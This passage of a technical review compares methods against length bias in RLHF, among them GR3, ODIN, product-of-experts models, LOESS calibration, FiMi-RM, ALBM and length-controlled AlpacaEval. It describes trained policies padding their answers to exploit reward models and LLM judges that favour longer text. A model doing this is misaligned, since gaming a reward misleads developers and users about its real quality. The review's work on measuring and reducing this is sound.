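The length term helped noticeably on one model and made little difference on the other three. SimPO did best on all four, but its lead did not come from shorter answers. On the instruct version of Llama 3, its answers averaged 1,825 in length, compared with 1,837 for DPO and 1,899 for the starting model. The margin also contributed to SimPO's results, since without it the win rate on the base version of Mistral was 16.8%, slightly below that of length-regularised DPO.

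### Rescaling the reward

Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), which Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, developed for GRPO, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\text{len}(y)/\overline{\text{len}}}$$

Here $\overline{\text{len}}$ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt. An essay can therefore be longer than an answer to a factual question for the same penalty, which a fixed penalty per token wouldn't allow.

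The argument for multiplying is that subtraction rewards short answers regardless of their quality. This is clearest in mathematics, where a wrong answer gets a reward of 0. Subtraction lets the policy raise its reward by making a wrong answer shorter, while multiplication keeps the reward at 0 whatever the length. With multiplication and an $\alpha$ of 0.33, the setting for mathematics, a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.68 for an answer of average length and 0.54 for one twice as long. For a reward of 0.1, the same difference in length lowers the result by only 0.015.

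This argument is weaker for chat, where rewards are rarely exactly 0, because GRPO divides the reward differences within a group by their standard deviation. If every answer in a group has a reward of 0.1 before the length penalty, the only differences are the small ones due to length, and the division enlarges them just as it would if the penalty were subtracted.

Multiplication also requires positive rewards, because shrinking a negative reward towards 0 would favour longer answers. Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer, as Hou and colleagues did for ChatGLM, and pass the difference through $\sigma(z)$, which puts it between 0 and 1.

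To choose $\alpha$, they run a short trial and take the largest value at which an answer with the group's top reward and average length almost always stays above the group's mean. For chat they used 0.00133, so doubling an answer's length from the average lowers its reward by only about 0.13%. This can still matter late in training. Suppose an answer of average length beats the reference by 7 points and one twice as long beats it by 8 (invented scores). After $\sigma(z)$, their rewards are 0.9991 and 0.9997. The difference of 0.0006 is smaller than the length penalty, so the shorter answer ends up with the higher reward. Early in training, with leads of 0 and 1 point, the rewards would be 0.50 and 0.73, and the penalty would be too small to change which answer ranks higher.

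This would fit what happened in training, where the answers first grew longer and then shrank. It also means GR3 can reverse a correct ranking, as a fixed penalty can. GR3 mostly does this when both answers are already much better than the reference, where a mistake probably matters less.

### Results for GR3

Li and colleagues trained two chat models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a reward model from 2025. On Arena-Hard-Auto, an LLM judge compares answers to difficult requests without adjustment for length. AlpacaEval gives a length-controlled win rate. The table shows the scores, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

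| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Plain GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, plain GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled its average answer length. GR3 raised the score to 92.8 and left the length almost unchanged. Plain GRPO therefore accounts for most of the gain, but GR3 matched or slightly exceeded its score with half the tokens. If the judge favours longer answers, as LLM judges often do, the comparison put GR3 at a disadvantage.

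The smaller model shows the clearest sign of padding. Under plain GRPO, its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose by 19 points, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 6 points while its answers there grew to 2.7 times their original length. With GR3, both scores rose.

All these figures come from a preprint by the team that designed GR3, and there doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet. The chat results also rest on one reward model and one family of policies. The team claims more generally that subtracting a penalty fails, and in its own runs subtraction made answers shorter and lowered the reward at every strength tried. Earlier work gives this claim mixed support. Singhal and colleagues had similar trouble on two of three datasets, but their penalty trained a working policy on RLCD, and Chen and colleagues' fixed penalty improved results at a given length. A direct test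 would compare GR3 with a carefully tuned fixed penalty on the same chat data, with people judging the answers.

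## Can a reward model score length and quality separately?

A reward model can only partly separate length from quality. In *ODIN*, researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland trained a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else, and discarded the length output before policy training. This almost removed the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policies did better than policies trained with a length penalty whose answers were equally long. But the remaining output still scored the longer answer higher in most pairs.

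### One network with two heads

Where an ordinary reward model takes one weighted sum of its last hidden layer as the score, ODIN takes two. These are its disentangled reward heads, a quality head with output $r_Q$ and a length head with output $r_L$. During training, the sum of the two takes the place of the usual reward in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w) + r_L(x,y_w) - r_Q(x,y_l) - r_L(x,y_l)\big)$$

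This loss depends only on the sum, so it doesn't determine how much each head contributes. If the longer answer wins 60% of pairs, as in the earlier example, the sum has to be about 0.4 higher for the longer answer, but the loss is the same whether that 0.4 comes from the length head or the quality head.

A second term settles the division:

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, \text{len})\big| - \rho(r_L, \text{len})$$

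Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. The term reaches its minimum, −1, when the length head's score has a perfect positive correlation with length and the quality head's score has none. Without the absolute value, the quality head could lower the loss by favouring short answers.

A third term, $|W_Q W_L^\top|$, pushes the two heads' weights towards being orthogonal, so that the heads use different directions in the hidden layer. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra terms but be useless, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. They give each extra term a coefficient of 1 and report that this needed little tuning.

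The correlation has to be computed over many answers, but in large-scale training each processor handles only part of a batch. If 128 pairs are spread evenly over eight processors, each has 16. For a head that ignores length, the correlation measured on 16 pairs would typically be off by about 0.26 in either direction, compared with 0.09 on all 128. ODIN therefore collects the rewards and lengths from all processors before computing the correlation, so that training is less affected by noise.

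### The reward model after training

Chen and colleagues trained on 22,065 English comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Both the reward model and the policy started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. In the test data, annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The table gives the results for the ordinary reward model and for ODIN's quality head alone, trained with and without the orthogonality term.

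| | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality head, no orthogonality term | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Quality head, all terms | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality head makes better use of the content.

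The last two columns are less favourable. When annotators preferred the shorter answer, the quality head still agreed with them less than half the time. Together with the 66% share, these figures imply that it scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. Some of this preference for length is legitimate, since longer answers are often better, and a model that must choose one answer in every pair will exaggerate a mild preference. But the fall from 78% to 73% is much smaller than the fall in correlation from 0.45 to almost zero would suggest.

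### A loophole between prompts

The likely reason is that ODIN measures the correlation across answers to different prompts. It does this once for the winning answers in a batch and once for the losing ones, so the two answers to the same prompt never enter the same correlation. The following invented rewards would satisfy the length term completely:

| Prompt | Losing answer | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|
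| Factual question 1 | 20 words, reward 0.1 | 60 words, reward 0.5 |
| Factual question 2 | 20 words, reward 0.3 | 60 words, reward 0.7 |
| Essay 1 | 220 words, reward 0.1 | 260 words, reward 0.5 |
| Essay 2 | 220 words, reward 0.3 | 260 words, reward 0.7 |

Among the winning answers, the essays score no higher on average than the shorter factual answers, so reward and length are uncorrelated. The same is true among the losing answers. But for every prompt, the longer answer scores 0.4 higher than the shorter one, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to write longer answers.

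A reward model can reach this state by lowering its scores equally for all answers to each prompt that calls for long ones, because this doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

Nobody seems to have checked how much of ODIN's result comes from this loophole. A suitable check would compare answers to the same prompt, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) did for a different remedy, a penalty it calls causal regularisation. It sampled 50 answers per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and found that shorter answers ranked higher as the penalty grew stronger. Another option is to define the penalty on pairs of answers, as Li and colleagues do, using the difference in length between the two answers instead of each answer's own length.

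### Comparing policies at equal length

A reward model is only useful for the policy it produces, and the judge used to compare policies may also be biased toward length. Suppose one method's best policy writes 260 tokens on average and scores 80 with an LLM judge, while another's writes 230 tokens and scores 74 (invented numbers). The judge may have given the first policy those 6 extra points for its length.

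Chen and colleagues therefore train many policies with each method, varying the learning rate, the KL penalty and other settings, and plot each policy's score against the average length of its answers. A policy is on the method's Pareto front if no other policy from that method scores higher with answers that are equally long or shorter. One method beats another at a given length if its front is higher there. This is fairer than a single win rate because it compares answers of similar length and shows each method at its best settings rather than at ones the researchers happened to choose.

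For the score, GPT-4 compared each policy with Vicuna-7B on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing every pair of answers in both orders. The win score is

$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{prompts}}$$

The win score for 150 wins, 90 ties and 60 losses is 80. It isn't a percentage and can go as high as 150. If each tie counts as half a win, the same results give an ordinary win rate of 65%, so differences in win score look twice as large as differences in win rate.

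A win score of 80 from these counts has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Because a front consists of the highest scores, it favours policies that scored well by chance, and a method with more runs benefits more from this. This put ODIN at a disadvantage, because the ordinary reward model had more runs.

### Results with PPO and ReMax

With both PPO and ReMax, ODIN's front was above the ordinary reward model's wherever answers averaged 210 tokens or more. Vicuna-7B's own answers averaged 220, and Chen and colleagues suspect that much shorter ones are poor. The ordinary reward model's front also included runs with reward clipping and length penalties, so ODIN outperformed the best combination of these measures the team had found. Adding the orthogonality term to ODIN improved the policies further.

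ODIN also did better than length penalties alone in a separate comparison with matched training settings, but that test may have been too easy. The strongest penalty the team tried was 0.001 per token, which lowers the reward by only 0.1 for an answer that is 100 tokens longer. The team also tried clipping rewards at 2 and at 4 points, so the rewards probably ranged over several points, and a larger penalty might have worked better.

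The human evaluation is more convincing because it compared policies whose responses had about the same average length, so a difference in average length can't explain the result. In this small study, eight college students compared ODIN's policies with length-penalty policies from the ordinary reward model's Pareto front, on 60 prompts per comparison. Their guidelines asked them to value brevity as well as relevance and clarity. They preferred ODIN at 230, 245 and 260 tokens with ReMax and at 230 and 240 with PPO, and its lead was largest at 260.

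In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy answered in 18 tokens that this is incorrect and that the sum is 8. A PPO policy trained with a length penalty made the same correction but padded its answer to 69 tokens by repeating itself and offering further help.

The choice of reward model made little difference to scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Policies trained with ODIN scored higher than policies with equally long responses trained with the ordinary reward model in 10 of 12 comparisons, always by less than a point. Chen and colleagues write that ODIN could do better at every length, but at 260 tokens the ordinary reward model's policy scored higher on two of the four tests.

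ODIN didn't stop answers from growing longer. Answers from some of the policies on its Pareto front averaged 260 tokens, 18% more than Vicuna-7B's. The increase may reflect better content, remaining length bias, or both.

### An earlier attempt with two experts

The idea of training a second scorer and then discarding it predates ODIN. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Wei Shen and colleagues at Fudan University trained two models, which they call experts. The main expert was a standard 7-billion-parameter reward model. The other, with 560 million parameters, was supposed to learn only length. They multiplied the experts' scores, an approach known as a product of experts, and fitted the result to the preference pairs. PPO then used only the main expert.

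The loss has no term for length, so Shen and colleagues steered the small expert towards length in three ways. They gave it less capacity and a higher learning rate, which both tend to favour simple patterns, and they added noise to the numbers that represent each token in its input. The noise obscures the meaning of the text but not its length. Once the small expert accounts for a preference, the combined prediction is already good, so training pushes the main expert less towards the same pattern.

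The method reduced length bias but did not eliminate it. For three main experts, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. The effect on policies was clearer. Starting from the same SFT model, PPO lengthened answers by 34% on one dataset and 36% on another with an ordinary reward model, compared with 14% and 16% with the product of experts. Human evaluators gave the new policy a win rate of 57% against ordinary PPO, with ties counting as half a win, and GPT-4 gave it 60%.

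The second expert must have learned something about content as well as length. Shen and colleagues tried experts of four sizes, and its accuracy was always within a point of the main expert's, reaching 66.7% against 67.5% at 7.1 billion parameters. Length alone can't explain that accuracy, because the preferred answer is the longer one in only 58% of pairs in the data, which came from Anthropic's HH collection. Discarding the second expert may therefore discard useful knowledge.

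However, a policy trained on the second expert's score alone wrote answers almost as long as ordinary PPO's, and a reward model not used in training scored them lower than the SFT model's answers. The expert had evidently learned considerable length bias along with the content. ODIN avoids some of this uncertainty by measuring length directly.

### Two heads or balanced data

Both methods change the loss and keep every preference pair, unlike bucket-based length balancing, which only changes the pairs. Keeping every pair helps when data are scarce, or when one side of a bucket is nearly empty and balancing would discard most of the bucket. ODIN also adds almost no computation, since its second head is only one more row of weights.

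Balancing, however, acts on the length gap between two answers to the same prompt, which policy training exploits. ODIN's length term acts on lengths across prompts and can miss that gap. This may explain why accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points when Singhal and colleagues balanced their data but by less than one point with ODIN. Their balanced reward models on WebGPT and Stack stopped using length and lost whatever accuracy it had provided, while ODIN's quality head may have kept some of that accuracy.

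Chen and colleagues mention the loss of accuracy as a drawback of balancing, but they didn't test balancing. A developer could combine the two approaches by training ODIN's heads on balanced pairs.

### Zero correlation and independence

Even for a single prompt, a reward can depend on length when the correlation between them is zero. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, equally good, get scores of 0, 1 and 0. The correlation is zero because the rise and the fall cancel, but a policy whose answers average 100 tokens can gain a point by doubling their length.

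Chen and colleagues report that two rank correlations also fell, from 0.42 and 0.34 to less than 0.01. These would detect a curve that keeps rising, even if it flattens out, but they would also miss this example, because its scores rise and then fall. Such a shape is plausible because *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* found scores that rose steeply only for short answers, and it criticises ODIN for assuming a linear relationship between length and score. Li and colleagues object to Pearson correlation for the same reason and instead penalise mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent.

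The example also shows that a correction can work on one set of answers and fail on another. The correlation is zero over all three lengths, but as strong as possible between 100 and 200 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a gap between measurement and optimisation, because developers remove the dependence on a fixed set of answers and the policy then writes different ones.

### Losing the informative part of length

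A stricter separation has its own cost. Suppose that true quality $q$ rises on average by 0.4 for every 100 tokens, because longer answers cover more of what the user asked. A quality head that measured $q$ perfectly would be correlated with length, and ODIN's loss would penalise it. The two heads can avoid the penalty by settling on

$$r_Q = q - 0.004\,\text{len}(y), \qquad r_L = 0.004\,\text{len}(y)$$

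The sum is still $q$, so the reward model predicts the labels as well as before. The quality head has no correlation with length, and the length head correlates perfectly with length. But once developers discard the length head, the policy trains on $q$ minus a fixed penalty of 0.004 per token. In the example of the changed tyre, the same penalty put the incomplete answer ahead of the complete one.

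Requiring the quality score to be fully independent of length would also remove nonlinear effects of length, but it would remove more of the useful signal too. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) take this stricter approach in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They regard methods such as ODIN as somewhat ad hoc, and prove that under certain assumptions one can recover the features of an answer that are independent of an unwanted attribute such as length. If complete answers tend to be longer, completeness would not be among those features.

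Lengths and preference labels alone can't show which part of the link between length and quality is worth keeping. According to Lamparth and colleagues, identifying that part takes stronger assumptions or more evidence, such as reliable quality labels or experiments that change one property of an answer at a time.

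## Can a correction adapt to the question and to the length itself?

Researchers have built corrections that follow a curved relation between length and reward. In their own tests, these usually do somewhat better than a fixed penalty per token. Adapting a correction to the question is harder, and the evidence that a reward model can do it is still limited.

A proof takes more words than a yes-or-no answer, so a correction that treats every question alike will be too harsh on one or too lenient on the other. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, think this explains why reward models lose accuracy when developers remove length bias. They contrast open-ended requests for an explanation, where people tend to prefer detail, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where people want a direct answer. Fein and colleagues allow for such differences in their goal,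 which is that length should not affect the reward when answers are equally correct. Rewards can still be related to length overall.

### Subtracting the usual reward for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, which they measure in characters:

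$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\text{len}(y))$$

The method estimates the bias at a given length from the rewards that answers of about that length usually get. A simple average over nearby answers would work, but it depends heavily on what counts as nearby. The preferred version therefore uses locally weighted regression (LOESS), which fits a separate straight line around each answer, using a window that contains a fixed share of the data, by default the nearest third. An answer at distance $d$ from the centre gets the weight $(1-(d/D)^3)^3$, where $D$ is the distance to the edge of the window. After the first fit, the procedure reduces the weight of answers far from the line and fits again, so that a few outliers don't distort it. The line's value at the answer's own length is the estimated bias, which the method subtracts from the reward.

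Here are six invented answers:

| Length in characters | 300 | 400 | 500 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The answers with 400 and 800 characters respond to the same prompt. If the window reaches 200 characters each way, a neighbour 100 characters away has a weight of 0.67. The neighbours lie symmetrically around the centre, so the line's value there is just the weighted average:

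$$\frac{0.67 \times 0.8 + 1.6 + 0.67 \times 1.2}{0.67 + 1 + 0.67} \approx 1.26$$

The same calculation at 800 characters gives 1.91. Subtracting these values from the scores leaves 0.34 for the shorter answer and −0.11 for the longer one. The longer answer originally scored 0.2 higher, but its score was slightly low for its length, while the shorter answer's score was high for its length.

LOESS needs no penalty strength because it fits the curve to each model's own scores. Scores from Eurus-RM-7B, one of the tested reward models, can differ by hundreds of points. A penalty of 0.001 per character left its correlation between reward and length at 0.31, while calibration reduced it to −0.01.

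The weak point is Huang and colleagues' assumption that the true reward is the same on average at every length, so that any average advantage of longer answers counts as bias. They acknowledge that this fails for some sets of prompts, such as one where every prompt asks for brevity, and add a constant $\gamma$ that multiplies the amount subtracted. Developers can lower $\gamma$ if they think length deserves some credit, but it applies to the whole set, so they can't set it differently for a proof and a yes-or-no question.

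The curve also pools answers to different prompts, so, like the pooled correlation, it depends partly on reward levels that the preference pairs do not determine.

### How well calibration worked

Huang and colleagues calibrated 33 reward models on RewardBench. LOESS raised the average score by 2.93 points, and the penalty raised it by 2.18. Applying both produced the paper's headline gain of 3.11 points. When the researchers first put all the models' rewards on a common scale, the penalty alone raised the average by 2.75 points, so most of LOESS's advantage on this test came from handling different reward scales.

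Correcting for length can also easily raise a RewardBench score, because the shorter answer is the right one in 60% of the benchmark's pairs. The average gain was largest at $\gamma = 1.4$, which subtracts more than the whole estimated bias and makes the reward favour short answers. A higher RewardBench score therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward model judges content better.

A second test is less open to this objection. The researchers used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 language models by their answers, then compared each ranking with the August 2024 Chatbot Arena ranking, which is based on people's votes. After LOESS calibration, agreement with the Arena ranking rose for six of the reward models and fell for two. Agreement rose for all eight when the Arena ranking was adjusted for length. That adjustment relies on a similar idea of what to correct,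 so the result from the unadjusted votes seems more informative.

Finally, the researchers used calibrated rewards to choose training pairs for DPO. A reward model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with average answer lengths in characters in brackets.

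| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original rewards | Length penalty | LOESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0% (1,521) | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0% (1,521) | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

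LOESS did best in all four cases. On Llama 3, the penalty achieved about four fifths of LOESS's improvement over the original rewards. It achieved less on Gemma 2, where answers became shorter than before training, which suggests that the penalty was too strong there.

Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor. The method suits DPO because all the answers exist before training starts. With PPO or GRPO, the policy keeps generating new answers, so developers would have to refit the curve as the policy changes. Huang and colleagues didn't test this. They also describe balanced data and ODIN but didn't test either. All these figures come from the method's designers, though a re-test followed in 2026.

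### Learning the shape of the bias first

LOESS corrects the scores but leaves the bias in the reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, by Kangwen Zhao and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China, describes FiMi-RM, a method for training the bias out. It starts with an ordinary, biased reward model. A small second network then learns to predict that model's scores from the length of the answer alone. This network receives the length as 32 numbers, encoded the way language models often encode a word's position, which helps it learn a curve.

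Once the small network has learned the curve, the reward model goes back to the preference pairs with an extra term in its loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\rho(r, f(\text{len}))\big|$$

Here $f$ is the small network's prediction and $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch. The extra term penalises the part of the reward that the small network can predict from length. The curve changes as the reward model changes, so the two networks alternate, training for eight steps each.

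This catches cases that a plain correlation with length misses. In the earlier example of equally good answers whose scores rose and then fell with length, FiMi-RM's small network would learn that rise and fall. Its predictions would correlate perfectly with the scores, and the loss would penalise that correlation.

On Anthropic's HH data, the fitted curve became much flatter beyond about 100 tokens, so a fixed penalty per token that suited short answers would be too large for long ones.

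Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model, a length penalty and ODIN. These are the accuracies for reward models that started from Gemma 2 9B:

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

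FiMi-RM was almost equally accurate whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. If the test pairs have the same mix of lengths as the HH data as a whole, the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 69% of pairs of unequal length, ODIN in 63% and FiMi-RM in 55%. The annotators preferred the longer answer in 59%. FiMi-RM removed much more of the preference for length than ODIN did, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The gap was larger on Qwen2.5-7B, where its accuracies were 73.6% and 65.7%.

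The team then used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers and to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. In all four combinations of method and base model, FiMi-RM had the highest length-controlled win rate against the SFT model. Its lead over ODIN ranged from 1.2 to 3.3 points. A win rate near 60% on AlpacaEval has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the smaller leads may be due to chance. The researchers left out PPO because it takes a lot of computing power and is sensitive to settings, and they didn't compare FiMi-RM with balanced data.

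FiMi-RM's correction adapts to length but not to the question. The small network does not take the prompt as input, so a 300-token proof and a 300-token reply to a yes-or-no question get the same correction.

### Adding length back for some questions

Bu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Du Xiaoman, tried to take the question into account. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), starts much like ODIN, with a quality head $r_Q$ and a length head $r_L$. But ODIN discards the length head after training, whereas ALBM keeps it and adds a third head, $g$, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

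$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

The preference pairs train this combined reward and each of the first two heads on its own. The extra terms that separate those two heads are much the same as ODIN's.

The method could rank both of the earlier pairs correctly, which no fixed penalty could do. The padded boiling-point answer led by 0.8 and was 80 tokens longer, and the complete tyre answer led by 0.4 and was 150 tokens longer. Suppose ALBM moves 0.012 per token from the quality head to the length head. By quality score alone, the padded answer then trails by 0.16, which is correct, but the complete tyre answer trails by 1.4, which is wrong. Setting $g=0$ for the boiling-point question and $g=1$ for the tyre question ranks both pairs correctly.

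With $g=1$, however, answers to the tyre question get their original reward, including any bonus for padding. The third head can indicate that a question needs a long answer, but not how long the answer should be. It also learns from the same labels as the rest of the model, so if annotators chose padded essays, it may learn to favour padding in essays.

### ALBM against balanced data and ODIN

Bu and colleagues trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT. Their comparison included data balanced with the same 10-token bins that Singhal and colleagues used.

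| Reward model | Accuracy | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 |

ALBM was the only correction that didn't reduce accuracy. In four further tests, on two other datasets and two other base models, it again beat balanced data and ODIN. But it beat the ordinary reward model in only one of the four, so the results only partly support the claim that adapting to the question recovers the lost accuracy.

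The researchers labelled pairs "length-sensitive" (third column) if the longer answer won and "length-neutral" (fourth column) if it didn't, whatever the kind of question. Even a yes-or-no question counts as length-sensitive if the annotator happened to prefer the longer reply. The table shows that ALBM keeps more of the overall preference for length than balancing does, but it doesn't show that ALBM keeps that preference for the right questions.

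A smaller experiment tests that directly. The researchers took comparisons from four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed between the two versions. Across the four forums, ALBM's change followed people's preference for length more closely than ODIN's or the ordinary model's. This is the best evidence that ALBM adapts to the question, but it comes from only four forums.

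Bu and colleagues' comparison is useful for judging length balancing because they designed neither balancing nor ODIN. The two methods' accuracies differed by at most about 1.2 points on each of the five tests, and balancing was ahead on three. Balancing also did better on WebGPT here than in Singhal and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy fell to 52.6%. The different starting models may explain this gap.

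ODIN's results vary surprisingly between papers. In these figures, it picked the longer answer in only about 48% of WebGPT pairs, less often than the annotators did, but in the ODIN paper's own test it did so in about 73%. How strongly it corrects for length must depend a good deal on the data or the implementation.

Bu and colleagues also ran PPO with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies with the one from the ordinary reward model. That policy's answers averaged 261 in length.

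| Policy | Average length | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The balanced reward model produced a working policy here, better than the SFT model, but its answers were less than half as long as the ordinary policy's and lost more often than they won. The judge's preference for length may explain some of those losses. ALBM's policy won more often than it lost, even with somewhat shorter answers. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts, but every percentage in its separate results for the two kinds of pair is even, which would fit 50 prompts of each kind. If there were 100 prompts in total, ALBM's 37 wins against 28 losses could easily be chance.

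### Telling a length limit from quality

A correction can adapt to the question only if the reward model uses the question, and many apparently don't. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained six reward models on OpenAssistant and then tested them with every prompt replaced by a random other one. Accuracy hardly changed. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 57.9% to 56.3%, and one based on Qwen2 1.5B rose from 63.9% to 64.4%. All six models preferred the same response as before in at least 85% of pairs.

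The preferred answer was longer in 59.8% of these test pairs, so a model could reach that accuracy by always choosing the longer answer. Cai and colleagues attribute the results to length bias. Other features that don't depend on the prompt, such as fluent writing or tidy formatting, would also be unaffected by the swap.

Although the models could use length, they couldn't follow instructions about it. When two answers were both suitable but only one kept to a stated limit, such as 150 words, the models chose that one about half the time. Training them directly on preference pairs with length limits in the prompts fixed this quickly, but it made them worse at judging content because they could predict the label just by checking the limit.

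Cai and colleagues therefore keep the answer fixed and vary the prompt. Suppose that the preferred answer to a question has 120 words and the rejected one 60. The method creates two comparisons:

- The 120-word answer should score higher for the original question than for the same question with a limit of 80 words, which it breaks.
- The 60-word answer should score higher for the question with a limit of 80 words, which it meets, than for the original question.

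Both comparisons go into the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the two prompts in place of the two answers. Cai and colleagues call this the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, and they also derive a version for DPO.

Each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so $\Delta\ell$ is zero and no pair can raise or lower the length weight. Bucket-based length balancing achieves this only on average.

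It is less obvious how the model learns which answer is better. With the original question, the preferred answer always wins its comparison and the rejected one always loses, which should pull their scores apart. But a model could also satisfy both comparisons by giving 1 point for meeting a length limit, −1 for breaking one, and 0 when there is none. It would then follow length instructions perfectly but ignore quality. The loss alone doesn't rule this out, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

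For those experiments, Cai and colleagues built a fairer test of quality. GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, making the preferred answer shorter in one version and longer in the other while keeping the meaning close to the original. Most ordinary reward models scored below 60% on these pairs. The team reports that its method improves how well several models judge quality and follow length instructions. But most users never state a word limit, so the method helps with a proof or a yes-or-no question only if what the model learns from explicit limits carries over to prompts that don't specify a length.

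### Assumptions and costs

| Method | Correction varies with | Main assumption | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc calibration | Length | Longer answers are no better on average | A batch of scored answers and seconds of computing |
| FiMi-RM | Length | Quality is uncorrelated with the fitted length curve | A small second network and further training |
| ALBM | The question | The prompt shows how much length should count | Two more heads, which slow scoring by 0.75% |
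| Response-conditioned modelling | A stated length limit | Lessons from stated limits carry over to other prompts | New prompts for existing answers |

Post-hoc calibration is the easiest to try for a developer who already has a reward model, and setting $\gamma$ to zero undoes it. There is better evidence that FiMi-RM reduces the preference for length between two answers to the same prompt. Of the three, only ALBM can in principle identify which questions deserve a long answer, but it has the smallest policy test.

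The papers on calibration, FiMi-RM and ALBM don't test these methods against one another, and only Bu and colleagues included balanced data. Apart from the re-test of calibration, the supporting results come from the teams that proposed the methods. FiMi-RM and response-conditioned modelling also share several authors, so their results are not fully independent.

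## What does a length-controlled win rate measure?

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers to a baseline's if the two were equally long. It adjusts the score of a finished model without changing the reward model or the policy, so a model that pads its answers will keep padding them. The correction still matters for testing the remedies described so far, because a judge that favors long answers can reward padding and so underrate a remedy that removes it. GPT-4 graded ChatGLM's policies without a length correction.

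Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues at Stanford developed the method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). AlpacaEval's designers did not control for length at first, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

### Setting the length term to zero

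For each AlpacaEval instruction, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts them from three terms:

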